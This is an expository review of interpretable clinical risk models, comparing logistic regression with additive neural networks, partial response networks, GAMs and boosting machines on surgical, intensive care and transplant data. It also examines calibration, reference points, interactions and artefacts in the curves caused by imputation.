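Both models were tested on the same patients, so an easy sample raises both AUCs, and overlapping intervals don't show that the models are equally good. An interval for the difference in AUC would be more useful, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the published intervals imply a difference between about −0.004 and +0.022, so the networks could be slightly worse than logistic regression or noticeably better. Narrowing that interval to ±0.005 would take about 600 deaths, or about 85,000 operations at this death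 rate, in the test set alone.

The average precisions are even less certain, because the intervals are about 0.15 wide and the gap between the models is 0.031. Both models do concentrate the deaths near the top of the list, since a random ranking would score about 0.007. AUC and average precision could still have a real reason to disagree about which model is better. AUC gives the same credit for moving a patient who died above any survivor, while average precision depends mostly on the highest-ranked patients. The networks may have moved some deaths up from the middle of the list while logistic regression put a few more at the very top. The top of the list matters more to a hospital with limited intensive care beds to assign after surgery.

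The predicted percentages are probably far too high, for the same reason as KAAM's in the heart disease data. Lee and colleagues made each death count 100 times as much as a survival during training, so a patient with a true risk of 0.8% would get a prediction of about 45%. They describe no correction and report no calibration, but they propose showing the probability to doctors.

### The curves beside straight lines

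Lee and colleagues plotted nine curves with the matching lines from logistic regression. The curves and lines mostly sloped in the same direction. For example, both models predicted a lower risk for patients who had received a higher peak dose of desflurane, an anaesthetic gas. This doesn't show that more gas prevents deaths, and the reason may be that anaesthetists tend to give frail patients less. Each model has its own vertical axis in these plots, so a reader can compare the shapes but can't tell from the height which model gives an attribute more influence.

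The clearest difference was in mean arterial pressure, averaged over the last ten minutes of the operation. Both very low and very high pressure are dangerous, and the network's curve rose at both ends, which a straight line can't do. Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about where the curve turns. Their results describe contributions that increase on either side of 60 mmHg, while their discussion gives higher risk below 50 and above 80.

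They then suggest that anaesthetists at this hospital could try to keep the pressure between 50 and 80 throughout surgery. However, the plotted curve covers only the average pressure over the last ten minutes. It also shows the effect of changing that average while everything else stays the same, which is often impossible. A patient whose pressure averaged 45 over those ten minutes must have spent some time below 50, and the model has a separate attribute for minutes below 50. The curve for average pressure therefore shows only part of the danger of low pressure. The model has six such attributes, for minutes below 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. They helped logistic regression too, because with six coefficients even a weighted sum can make the risk climb faster as pressure drops.

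Another curve showed lower risk with longer anaesthesia. Lee and colleagues call this odd and suggest that very long cases were too rare to shape the curve, or that patients who died hadn't spent much longer under anaesthesia than survivors. Selection could also produce the pattern, because surgeons may reserve long planned operations for patients who can withstand them, while some of the sickest patients have short emergency procedures. Whatever the cause, the pattern could help prediction, but it is not a reason to prolong an operation.

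For diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, the risk rose as the minimum fell and as the average increased. A lower minimum or a higher average means a deeper drop if the other value stays the same, so together the curves may show that sudden falls in pressure are dangerous. But the two attributes are correlated, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

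Lee and colleagues sensibly warn that an attribute's effect may not reflect physiology and that changing its value may not reduce the patient's risk. Their example is the arterial line, a tube in an artery that lets the anaesthetist monitor blood pressure continuously. It was among the largest contributions for two patients who died, but leaving it out wouldn't have saved them, since anaesthetists place arterial lines in patients they already consider at risk. The same warning applies to the proposed pressure range.

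These were the ten largest contributions for each of the two patients:

| Patient 1 | Contribution | Patient 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial line | 0.993 | Surgery on the brain or spinal cord | 1.080 |
| ASA score of 4 | 0.939 | Arterial line | 0.993 |
| Minimum diastolic pressure, 22 | 0.269 | Minimum diastolic pressure, 19 | 0.271 |
| Age 81 | 0.259 | Minimum haemoglobin, 7.6 | 0.184 |
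| Average diastolic pressure, 68 | 0.234 | Phenylephrine rate at end, 43 | 0.177 |
| Phenylephrine rate at end, 45 | 0.191 | Highest phenylephrine rate, 43 | 0.174 |
| Highest phenylephrine rate, 45 | 0.176 | Minimum mean arterial pressure, 17 | 0.132 |
| Minimum mean arterial pressure, 30 | 0.122 | Age 69 | 0.094 |
| Average heart rate, 95 | 0.104 | Average diastolic pressure, last 10 minutes, 72 | 0.043 |
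| Average diastolic pressure, last 10 minutes, 74 | 0.060 | Hours of anaesthesia, 3.9 | 0.001 |

The ASA score is the anaesthetist's rating of how ill the patient is, and phenylephrine is a drug that raises blood pressure. Six of the first patient's ten entries concern blood pressure or the drug used to support it. Together they add up to 1.05, more than the top entry, the arterial line, but a doctor reading the list sees six minor factors. A single entry for blood pressure would be more useful, and because the model is additive, it can be made by summing the six contributions.

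Age also has a smaller effect in the table than a doctor might expect. The values for ages 81 and 69 differ by 0.165 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by only 1.18. This is the effect of age among patients with the same ASA score, haemoglobin and other attributes, which already account for much of older patients' frailty.

Lee and colleagues used each attribute's average contribution to choose which curves to plot. This is a poor measure of importance, because centring the curves would make every average zero. A better measure would again be how much the contribution varies between patients.

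### What richer inputs do for logistic regression

The logistic regression in this study had no spline terms. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression can represent curved effects, but they describe this as tedious because someone has to divide blood pressure into categories by hand. Splines avoid that step, but three spline coefficients for each continuous attribute would add up to about 150, still a lot for 389 deaths. A GAM with penalized curves would therefore have been the natural comparison to show whether the networks added anything beyond curved effects.

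The heart transplant study gives some idea of how much curves can improve on straight lines. A points chart derived from its logistic regression, with only straight lines, had an AUC 0.015 to 0.022 lower than the GAM and the explainable boosting machine. The neural additive model in that study was no better than the straight lines. A gain of 0.015 to 0.022 would have more than closed the 0.009 gap in the surgical data.

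In *Predicting Risk of Type 2 Diabetes*, Turi, Buchner and Grigsby-Toussaint (2017) fitted risk curves made of straight segments, using a method that automatically finds the knots where the segments join. Their data covered 5,471 American adults, 728 of whom had diabetes. The curve for diastolic pressure was U-shaped, with higher risk below 55 and above 83 mmHg. Letting the curves bend changed the description of risk much more than the ranking of patients. The AUC was 0.847, which they report in their results as not significantly different from that of plain logistic regression, although they call the difference significant in their discussion. Adding interactions raised the AUC to 0.851.

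Logistic regression sometimes does worse than a neural network because it was given less information. Eschenfeldt, Kartoun and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of factors associated with extended recovery time after colonoscopy*, predicted which patients would need more than 85 minutes to recover. A logistic regression on the staff involved, the drugs given and basic patient facts had an AUC of 0.697. A neural network that also used the patient's pain, alertness, heart rate and blood pressure had an AUC of 0.723. With these attributes added, logistic regression reached 0.722. Almost the entire gap came from the extra attributes, so this result gives no evidence about splines.

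In a much larger comparison that kept the inputs the same, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*) used data from the first six hours of intensive care to predict death within 30 days. The test set included 1,042 deaths. They summarized each measurement by its mean, minimum, maximum, last value and count, which, with age and sex, made 1,587 columns. With both a minimum and a maximum, a weighted sum can raise the predicted risk for very low and very high readings, so these columns partly substitute for splines.

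Logistic regression on these columns had an AUC of 0.884, and an average of five neural networks had 0.897. The interval for the difference ran from 0.008 to 0.017, so the advantage was real, whereas 87 deaths would be too few to establish one. About half of it came from averaging, since a single network beat logistic regression by only 0.0065. Averaging five logistic regressions didn't help. The networks could also combine attributes freely, so some of the remaining gain may come from interactions, which a model with one network per attribute can't represent.

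The measurement counts mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Removing them lowered the AUC of logistic regression by 0.011, and a regression on the counts alone reached 0.790. Nurses measure unstable patients more often, so a count reflects how worried the staff were. The counts help prediction within one hospital but may fail in another with different routines.

### Accuracy in the wider record

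Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and a machine learning model for *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. The comparisons came from 71 clinical studies published between January 2016 and August 2017. They judged a comparison to be at low risk of bias if the validation was sound and both models used the same attributes and the same methods for handling continuous values, selecting variables and correcting for rare outcomes.

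In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero on the logit scale (the log-odds of the AUC), with an interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, machine learning would average between about 0.77 and 0.83. In the other 137 comparisons, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly looked for curved effects in the logistic regression, so even without them it often did about as well as machine learning. Lee and colleagues' comparison would probably count as high risk, because they describe the extra weight on deaths only for the networks, and Christodoulou and colleagues treated unclear reporting as a risk.

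The review covers models that are now about ten years old, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the review compared only AUCs and didn't examine why results differed between studies. Hu and colleagues still conclude that no method is best for all clinical tables, and that better data will usually help more than a more complex model. Flexible methods also need more patients. In one study they cite, random forests needed more than 20 times as many outcomes per attribute as logistic regression to give stable results.

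Averages across different studies can favor either regression or machine learning. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) gives typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.84 to 0.88 for neural networks on clinical tables. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of stroke models, found averages of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, with the machine learning results ranging from 0.65 to 0.98. Such averages can't isolate the effect of the model because the patients, attributes and tests differ between studies, a limitation *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* acknowledges for its own figures.

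Comparisons on the same patients are more informative if there are enough patients. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* found nearly identical AUC and calibration for logistic regression and three tree-based models. It attributes this to the almost straight-line effects of age and body mass index on the log scale, which leave little for a flexible model to add. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, the AUCs were within 0.015 of one another. But with only 78 patients, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.031 or more, so it rightly avoids calling the models equivalent.

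The newest neural networks for tables don't change this conclusion much. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested three networks pretrained on simulated tables. Such a network takes a hospital's data as a prompt and returns risks without further training. Ebrahim simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared the networks with a penalized logistic regression. Each network's average calibration error was about the same as the regression's in 40 to 44 of the 48 main scenarios. The networks were clearly better only when there were 200 patients and 3% of them had the outcome. In a second set of 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the networks did better than the regression in 25% to 38%, mostly those with small datasets and many attributes, and clearly worse in none.

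In the same simulation, with only 200 patients, the GAM had the largest calibration error of all the models, four to five percentage points on average, even where the true effects were smooth curves that only the GAM could represent exactly. More patients reduced the error, but when the outcome occurred in 3% of patients, the regression and the two better networks gave well-calibrated risks in only 35% to 50% of samples, even with 3,000 patients. Deaths after surgery are rarer still, so a hospital that wanted to show doctors risk percentages from a model like Lee and colleagues' would first have to check them against deaths among its own patients.

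## Extracting effect curves from a trained network: the partial response network

Researchers who give each attribute its own network decide before training that the model will be additive, and they need a way to choose which pairs of attributes get a surface. In *The Partial Response Network*, Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019) instead propose first training an ordinary network, in which every attribute can interact with every other, and then extracting curves and surfaces from it. These form a new model that a hospital can use to make predictions without the original network.

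### From the network to the curves

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers shift every attribute so that its median is zero and train a network on all of them.
2. They set every attribute to its median, vary one at a time, and record how the network's log-odds change. They then do the same for every pair.
3. They enter the resulting curves and surfaces into a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which removes those that contribute little.
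4. They build a second network with separate blocks of units for the remaining curves and surfaces, using weights copied from the first network.
5. They train the second network further on the patients' outcomes. They can then repeat steps 2 and 3 on it for a final selection.

Write F for the first network's log-odds and r for the reference profile, which here has the median value of every attribute. F(xᵢ; r) is the result when attribute i has the value xᵢ and all the others stay at the reference. Then

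f₀ = F(r)

fᵢ(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ; r) − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = F(xᵢ, xⱼ; r) − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

The surface fᵢⱼ contains only what the two curves miss, and it is zero wherever either attribute has its reference value. Similar subtractions give the terms for three or more attributes, completing a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. Its terms add up to exactly the network's log-odds for every patient, even those far from the reference. The approximation comes from keeping only the curves and surfaces.

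Nine attributes give nine curves and 36 surfaces, too many for a doctor to check. The lasso removes some of them by choosing the regression coefficients β that minimize the misfit plus λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …). In the simplest case, this moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and one of 0.05 becomes zero, which removes its curve or surface. The lasso can stretch or flatten a curve, but only the retraining in step 5 can change its shape in other ways.

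The second network starts with the same predictions as the lasso model. For each curve, it has a copy of the first network's hidden units that receives only that attribute, with the output weights multiplied by β. Each surface needs one copy that receives both attributes and one for each attribute alone. Retraining can therefore replace an apparent interaction with two separate curves if they fit better.

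### How the reference point changes a curve

Suppose a network has learned this formula for the log-odds of death, where a is age in decades above 60 and t is temperature in degrees above 37 °C:

F = −2 + 0.3a − 0.4t + 0.2at

If the reference patient is 60 years old with a temperature of 37 °C, the age curve is 0.3a, so risk rises with age. If the reference temperature is 35 °C instead, t is −2 and the age curve becomes 0.3a − 0.4a = −0.1a, so risk appears to fall with age. The network is the same in both cases. The predictions are also the same as long as the model keeps the age-temperature surface, which changes from 0.2at to 0.2a(t + 2) and offsets the change in the age curve.

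Instead of using a single reference patient, one can average over all patients, as Vallon and colleagues did for prostate cancer. Each patient gets the same age but keeps their own temperature. If three quarters of the patients have a temperature of 37 °C and the rest 35 °C, the average t is −0.5.

| Others held at | Change in log-odds per decade of age |
|---|---|
| 37 °C | +0.3 |
| 35 °C | −0.1 |
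| Each patient's own temperature, averaged | +0.2 |

The averaged curve doesn't depend on one arbitrary profile, but it describes neither group of patients, and it would change in a hospital with more cold patients. Both methods can also create implausible patients, such as someone in a deep coma whose other measurements are all typical. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this averaging with a kind that uses only values likely to occur together. The second kind is more realistic, but it can show an effect for an attribute the model ignores if that attribute is related to one the model uses.

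Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023), in *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, tried both the median reference and averaging on several datasets and were surprised to get similar curves. Weak interactions would produce this similarity. For example, without the interaction term 0.2at, all three rows of the table would show +0.3. The final models for their diabetes data had no surfaces.

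A lasso coefficient far from 1 also suggests that the reference patient represents the others poorly. If the lasso removed the surface in the example, it would have to rescale the 37 °C curve from 0.3 to about 0.2 to fit the average patient, a coefficient of about 0.67. For the 35 °C curve, the coefficient would be about −2, which turns the curve upside down. In Walters and colleagues' models for real data, the coefficients were close to 1.

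### Predicting death in intensive care

Two studies applied these ideas to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Both used measurements from the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital, which occurred in about 11% of admissions.

Olier, Sansom and colleagues drew a curve for each of 25 attributes in *Using MLP partial responses to explain in-hospital mortality in ICU*, but didn't build a new model from the curves. On 7,529 admissions, the network's AUC was 0.810, compared with 0.803 for logistic regression. They argue that the curves reveal nonlinear effects of attributes that were non-significant in logistic regression. Their examples include the eye and verbal scores of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness.

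A simpler explanation for the missing significance is that the model included the eye, motor and verbal scores as well as their total, so a regression can hardly separate the four. Their coefficients were all around 4 in size, with standard errors of about 7.5. But one more eye point also adds a point to the total, so its combined effect was −4.69 + 3.92 = −0.77, a clear fall in risk. The network's curves have the same problem. The verbal curve, which rises up to a score of 3, shows the effect of improving the verbal score while the other two scores and the total stay the same, which is impossible.

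Olier and colleagues also describe patients as having no risk when their values lie where a curve is flat at zero, but zero only means that the attribute contributes as much as it does at its reference value. A patient with zero on every curve still has the reference patient's risk of dying.

Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, used only the total coma score and followed all five steps. They kept 1,507 of their 7,532 admissions, with about 190 deaths, for the final test. One set of models used the averages of nine measurements, and the other added five standard deviations, which show how much a measurement varied over the two days.

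| Model | Terms, averages only | Test AUC | Terms, with standard deviations | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9 | 0.785 | 14 | 0.797 |
| Sparse additive model with splines | 9 | 0.739 | 14 | 0.744 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 19 | 0.790 | 24 | 0.793 |
| Original network | – | 0.802 | – | 0.815 |
| Partial response network, after second lasso | 11 | 0.807 | 12 | 0.812 |

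The extracted model ranked patients about as well as the original network. Its advantage over logistic regression is less certain. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the published intervals imply an AUC advantage of 0.005 to 0.039 with averages only and −0.002 to 0.032 with the standard deviations included.

The comparison with the spline model is uninformative because that model was evidently penalized too heavily or fitted badly. It did worse than logistic regression even on the training data (0.735 against 0.774), although splines can reproduce the straight lines that logistic regression fits. A GAM with a well-chosen penalty would have been a fairer test.

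Walters and colleagues show a calibration plot only for the extracted model. They call the agreement between predicted and observed risks nearly perfect, and it looks very good for the low risks that most patients had. They describe the plot as out-of-sample but label it as validation data, which they had also used to choose the model. Without similar plots for logistic regression, the original network or the boosting machine, readers cannot tell whether extraction improved calibration.

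The 11 terms were seven curves and four surfaces. Each surface combined the coma score with systolic pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate or temperature. Glucose dropped out, and systolic pressure appeared only in a surface, while diastolic pressure had its own curve. Once the standard deviations were available, the lasso dropped average diastolic pressure and selected a curve for systolic pressure instead. The two pressures are closely related, so the lack of a curve for one doesn't show that it is unimportant.

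Risk fell steadily as the coma score rose. It increased at both low and high respiratory rates, more steeply at the high end. It also increased at low temperatures, but the temperature curve was nearly straight over the range that included most patients. Walters and colleagues suggest that this is why logistic regression did so well. Retraining changed the curves only slightly.

Part of the high risk at low temperatures may come from cardiac arrest, because doctors in those years often cooled patients after one. The temperature curve is therefore not evidence that warming a cold patient would help.

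### Reading the model as a nomogram

A nomogram is a printed chart on which a doctor looks up the points for each of a patient's values, adds them, and reads the risk from a final scale. Doctors already use nomograms based on logistic regression. An additive model with curves works the same way, because the height of each curve at the patient's value is that value's contribution to the log-odds.

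The invented formula can be turned into a score with 10 points for each unit of log-odds. An 80-year-old with a temperature of 38 °C gets 6 points for age, −4 for temperature and 4 from the surface, or 6 in total. Those 6 points add 0.6 to the constant of −2, so her log-odds are −1.4 and her risk is 19.8%.

On a traditional chart, each attribute is a line marked with its values. The marks are evenly spaced only if the effect is linear. If the effect is U-shaped, as for respiratory rate, the line doubles back, so a plot is easier to read. A surface needs a two-way table. With four surfaces involving the coma score, a doctor has to look up that score five times to find its full effect.

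*Enhanced survival prediction using explainable artificial intelligence in heart transplantation* (Lisboa, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of this kind that predicts death within a year from nine curves and one surface. Risk was higher for the youngest and oldest recipients, rose almost linearly with the donor's age, and started to climb once the donor heart had been without blood supply for about three and a half hours. On 4,750 later transplants, the model's AUC was 0.628, compared with 0.635 for a deep neural network and 0.634 for an explainable boosting machine. Neither difference was statistically significant.

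In a calibration test, the extracted model showed no clear miscalibration (p = 0.135), but the deep network did (p < 0.001). The extracted model included the transplant year, which may have helped, because mortality had fallen from 12.3% in the training data to 9.8%.

Lisboa and colleagues present the model as a way to help decide who should receive a donor heart. They trained it only on transplant recipients, so it estimates risk after the operation. To decide who would gain most, doctors would also need to know how long each patient would live without a transplant.

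### What the dropped terms contained

Lisboa and colleagues treat interactions among three or more attributes as noise. Olier and colleagues, who also dropped pairwise interactions, concede that this could be a strong assumption. To test it, Walters and colleagues simulated data in which the risk was the product of three attributes, each between 0 and 1. The best possible AUC was 0.836. The original network reached 0.832, and an extracted model with only three curves reached 0.830.

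This was an easy test, as they partly acknowledge by saying that the product isn't a pure interaction. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and for small risks the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the risk. The average risk here was 12.5%, so a sum of three separate curves was already close to the right model.

A harder case has three yes-or-no attributes, each present in half of the patients independently of the others. The risk is 80% if an odd number are present and 20% otherwise. Averaging makes every curve and surface flat, so the extracted model gives everyone a risk of 50%. Its AUC is 0.5, while the full model's is 0.8. Few diseases behave like this, but a milder version could affect a small group of patients without changing the overall AUC much.

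Because the full decomposition is exact, researchers can measure the part of each patient's prediction that is due to three or more attributes. Before applying the lasso, they can subtract the constant, all the curves and all the surfaces from the original network's log-odds, which leaves exactly that part. A list of the patients with the largest remainders would show where the simplified model departs from the network, but neither intensive care study reports such a list.

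Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, offers a quick way to measure interactions of any order. It takes two patients, swaps one attribute between them, and compares the log-odds before and after:

Q = F(first) − F(first, swapped) − F(second, swapped) + F(second)

In an additive model, all the terms cancel and Q is zero. In the invented model, swapping the ages of an 80-year-old at 38 °C and a 60-year-old at 35 °C gives Q = −1.4 + 2.4 + 1.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, so age interacts with temperature. If Q is zero for every attribute and every possible pair of patients, the model must be additive. Researchers could check a partial response network for missing higher-order terms by subtracting all the surfaces from the original network and then calculating Q for what is left.

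Di Cecco also suggests drawing the same curve from several reference points. If the curves coincide after centring, a reader can treat them as the attribute's effect in the model. Otherwise, each curve is valid only for its own reference patient. On house price data, the curves for income barely changed when a penalty on Q removed the network's interactions, but those for latitude and longitude changed and stabilised only once the interactions were small.

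The same experiments suggest that a network can contain many interactions that add little to its accuracy. A light penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. An interaction's initial size only weakly predicted whether it would survive the penalty, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. Some of the surfaces extracted from an unpenalized network may therefore be by-products of training. The lasso gives some protection against this because it keeps a surface only if it helps predict patients' outcomes.

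Interactions can also come from the scale on which researchers decompose the model. Suppose 90% of patients with neither of two risk factors survive five years, and each factor doubles the hazard, the momentary rate of death. With one factor, survival is 0.9², or 81%. With both, it is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Each factor alone lowers survival by nine percentage points, but together they lower it by 24.4, even though their effects add on the log-hazard scale. Langbein and colleagues prove that this happens even in the standard Cox survival model without interaction terms.

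This matters for one of Langbein and colleagues' examples, a model of survival with eye cancer. A small tumour and a low rate of cell division each improved predicted survival, but together they improved it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Langbein and colleagues suggest that the two attributes are partly redundant. The survival scale alone could produce the same pattern, because survival can't exceed 100%. Decomposing the log-hazard would help distinguish the two explanations.

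### Extracting the model or building it directly

Extraction needs only a model's predictions, so a hospital can use it on a model it already has, even a published score that nobody can retrain. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* uses an averaging version of the method on five models that predict death after heart transplantation. As a check, the procedure should find only single-attribute effects in a logistic regression and recover the published score's known thresholds.

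All five nomograms met a preset criterion of keeping at least 90% of the amount by which the source model's AUC exceeded 0.5. For a source AUC of 0.65, that allows a loss of 0.015. The direct comparisons with other models are more useful. The nomograms from the three machine learning models did better than a neural additive model, and their AUCs were not detectably different from those of a GAM or an explainable boosting machine, which had more terms than the nomograms. The extra steps therefore brought no measurable gain in accuracy over fitting a GAM directly.

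With few patients, an unrestricted network may be a poor starting point. In Di Cecco's tests on 768 people examined for diabetes, an ordinary network had an average AUC of 0.812, while models built to be additive or nearly additive had 0.837 to 0.845. On 303 people with suspected heart disease, the ordinary network had 0.895 and the other models had 0.905 to 0.926.

Extraction can remove some of this instability. Lisboa and colleagues trained networks from ten random starting points on a subset of the same diabetes data. The original networks and the extracted models had the same average AUC, 0.899, but the standard deviation fell from 0.036 to 0.006. Four attributes appeared in every extracted model, and a fifth appeared in four of the ten. All the runs used the same patients, so they don't show how much the curves would change in a new sample. Lisboa and colleagues leave uncertainty bands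 to future work.

After retraining, the partial response network differs little from an additive network trained directly. It too learns its curves from the patients' outcomes, and takes only its choice of terms from the first network. A hospital that wants to know what its existing model has learned should therefore look at the curves from before retraining. Without an existing model, a hospital can skip the first network and fit a GAM with a few selected surfaces.

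## One intensive care dataset, many different curves

Researchers have tried many additive models on the intensive care records in MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, so we can compare the models' curves for the same patients. Most use a version with 24,508 patients, 12% of whom died, and 17 attributes, including age, systolic pressure and bilirubin, a product of the breakdown of red blood cells. The best models predict deaths about equally well, but their curves differ in ways that would matter to a doctor.

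### Networks that can jump

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, described a GAM with one network per attribute, the same basic design as the model for surgical patients. Their main addition was a unit for sharp jumps. An ordinary unit multiplies its input by a weight, and a nearly vertical rise needs a huge weight, which training in small steps rarely reaches. The new unit, called exp-centred or ExU, computes

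h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

where b sets the position of the jump, and f turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If w is 4, e^w is about 55, and the unit's output climbs from 0 to 1 while x increases by only 0.018. Making the climb twice as steep takes an increase in w of just 0.7.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the ExU unit on 100 evenly spaced input values, each given a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the correct curve jumps from one value to the next. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network with 1,024 ordinary units still produced a fairly smooth curve, while one with ExU units reproduced most of the jumps. Reproducing jumps isn't necessarily desirable with real patients, though, because many apparent jumps are due to chance.

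To keep chance jumps out of the curves, the software switches off random units and penalizes large weights during training, as in the surgical model, and it also penalizes large contributions. For the same reason, Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 networks, each trained on a different random selection of patients. They plotted the separate curves as faint overlapping lines. The shape is uncertain where the lines spread apart, and it may be less certain than it looks even where they coincide, because any two networks share nearly nine tenths of their training patients.

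On MIMIC-II, the jumpy and smooth networks had the same AUC, about 0.829, so the AUC was no reason to prefer either set of curves. Averaging raised the AUC to 0.830.

### Three studies, nearly the same scores

Chang and colleagues, whose GAMs gave conflicting results for criminal defendants in Florida, also compared nine GAM algorithms on MIMIC-II. Two versions of the explainable boosting machine and two of XGBoost use small decision trees, which the researchers limited to one split each in XGBoost. The fifth algorithm uses penalized cubic splines. The sixth, the fused lasso additive model, fits a curve with its own height at each distinct value and penalizes differences between neighbouring heights, which produces flat stretches with occasional steps. The others are logistic regression with straight lines and two simple methods that first divide each attribute into up to 255 bins.

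They split the patients at random into 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing, and did this five times. Each test set had about 3,700 patients and 450 deaths. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, published a newer comparison that includes both splines and neural additive models. These are the AUCs from the three studies:

| Model | Agarwal and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
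|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, straight lines | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.796 |
| GAM with splines | – | 0.828 | 0.825 |
| Explainable boosting machine, no interactions | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | – | 0.834 |
| XGBoost with interactions | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.844 |

(Agarwal and colleagues call their measure the area under the precision-recall curve. With 12% mortality, 0.791 would be an astonishing score for logistic regression on that measure, and it nearly equals the ordinary AUC in the other two studies, so the label is probably a mistake.)

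Allowing nonlinear effects raises the AUC by 0.03 to 0.04, more than in the surgical or heart transplant data. The method used to fit those effects matters much less. The boosting machine scores higher than the splines by 0.006 in one study and 0.010 in the other, while scores in both studies vary by about 0.01 between test sets. Adding interactions raises the AUC by roughly another 0.01, and a random forest, which averages many large trees, reached 0.860 in Chang and colleagues' tests.

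Some smoothing is necessary. One of the simple methods gave each of the 255 bins its own coefficient, with no smoothing across neighboring bins, and had an AUC of only 0.811. The average bin has 67 training patients and eight deaths, so the standard error of its log-odds is almost 0.4.

### Age, bilirubin and blood pressure

Most of what Agarwal and colleagues found agrees with medical knowledge. Risk increases with age, fastest after 80, and is lowest for a heart rate between 60 and 80. The age curve also has small oddities, such as slightly higher risk at 18 and 19 and a bump at 90. Agarwal and colleagues note that jumps at round numbers often have social causes. The bump could also be an artefact of anonymization, because US privacy rules require hospitals to group patients over 89 together before releasing their records.

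The bilirubin curve is low up to about 2 or 3, the normal range, and rises strongly above 15 to 20. It then dips near 35 and falls again above 50. Agarwal and colleagues believe the fall above 50 reflects dialysis and other effective treatment, and they leave the dip near 35 for further investigation. But such high values are rare, and the separate networks' curves spread apart wherever there are few patients, so chance explains both features at least as well.

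Another surprising effect is probably correct. Patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying than other intensive care patients. Doctors told Agarwal and colleagues that this was plausible because AIDS is a fairly treatable reason for being in intensive care, and someone admitted for it was usually not admitted for something worse. The effect reflects who is admitted to the unit and doesn't mean that AIDS is protective.

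For systolic pressure, risk is lowest near 120 and rises on both sides. On the high side, it drops slightly just after 175, 200 and 225 before rising again. The differences between the algorithms are most instructive for this curve and the one for blood oxygen.

### The dip at 332

The P/F ratio measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and a low ratio is dangerous. The curves from the boosting machine, the fused lasso and the neural additive model all drop sharply at exactly 332 and return to their previous level right after. No property of the lungs could explain why a patient at 332 is much safer than one at 331 or 333.

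The drop in the curve comes from how missing values were filled in. Most patients never had their ratio measured, usually because they seemed well enough not to need it. Whoever prepared the data gave all of them a ratio of 332, the average of the measured values. A large group of fairly healthy patients therefore sits at a value that otherwise belongs to moderately ill ones, and the curve drops there to the healthier group's risk.

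A smooth curve can't drop and recover within one unit. In Chang and colleagues' plots, the spline is distorted all the way from 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk of patients in that region. An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose measured patients with ratios around 332 should have a contribution of +0.3 and the unmeasured patients −0.5, and that the unmeasured make up 80% of everyone in that neighbourhood. If the curve has to give all of them about the same value, the best compromise is close to

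0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.34

A patient with a measured ratio of 340 then gets a contribution of −0.34 instead of +0.3. If the correct prediction for her is 20%, the model predicts under 12%. The jagged curve gives a wrong contribution only to the few patients whose measured ratio is 332.

Predicting each missing value from the patient's other attributes may not help, because Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that such methods can also introduce problems into a curve. A simple remedy is to add a yes-or-no attribute for "not measured", which gives the unmeasured patients their own contribution and lets the spline fit the measured ones. But the analyst has to know about the problem first, and can see it in the jagged curve or in a histogram of the ratio, which has an enormous spike at 332.

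Chen and colleagues describe a more dangerous case in a dataset of pneumonia patients. Heart rate was missing for 91% of them, apparently because staff recorded it only when it was abnormal, and the missing values were entered as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. Across that gap, the boosting machine's curve was flat at +0.22, a level set by the abnormal rates on either side, while its value for the patients entered as zero was −0.04. If a hospital entered a normal rate of 80 into this model, it would overestimate the patient's odds of dying by about 30%.

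No test on the same data would reveal this error, because no test patient has a normal rate on record either. Chen and colleagues corrected it by redrawing the curve between 38 and 125 at about the level for patients whose rate was entered as zero. This is sensible if the missing rates were normal. It is also easy in an additive model, because redrawing one curve does not change the others.

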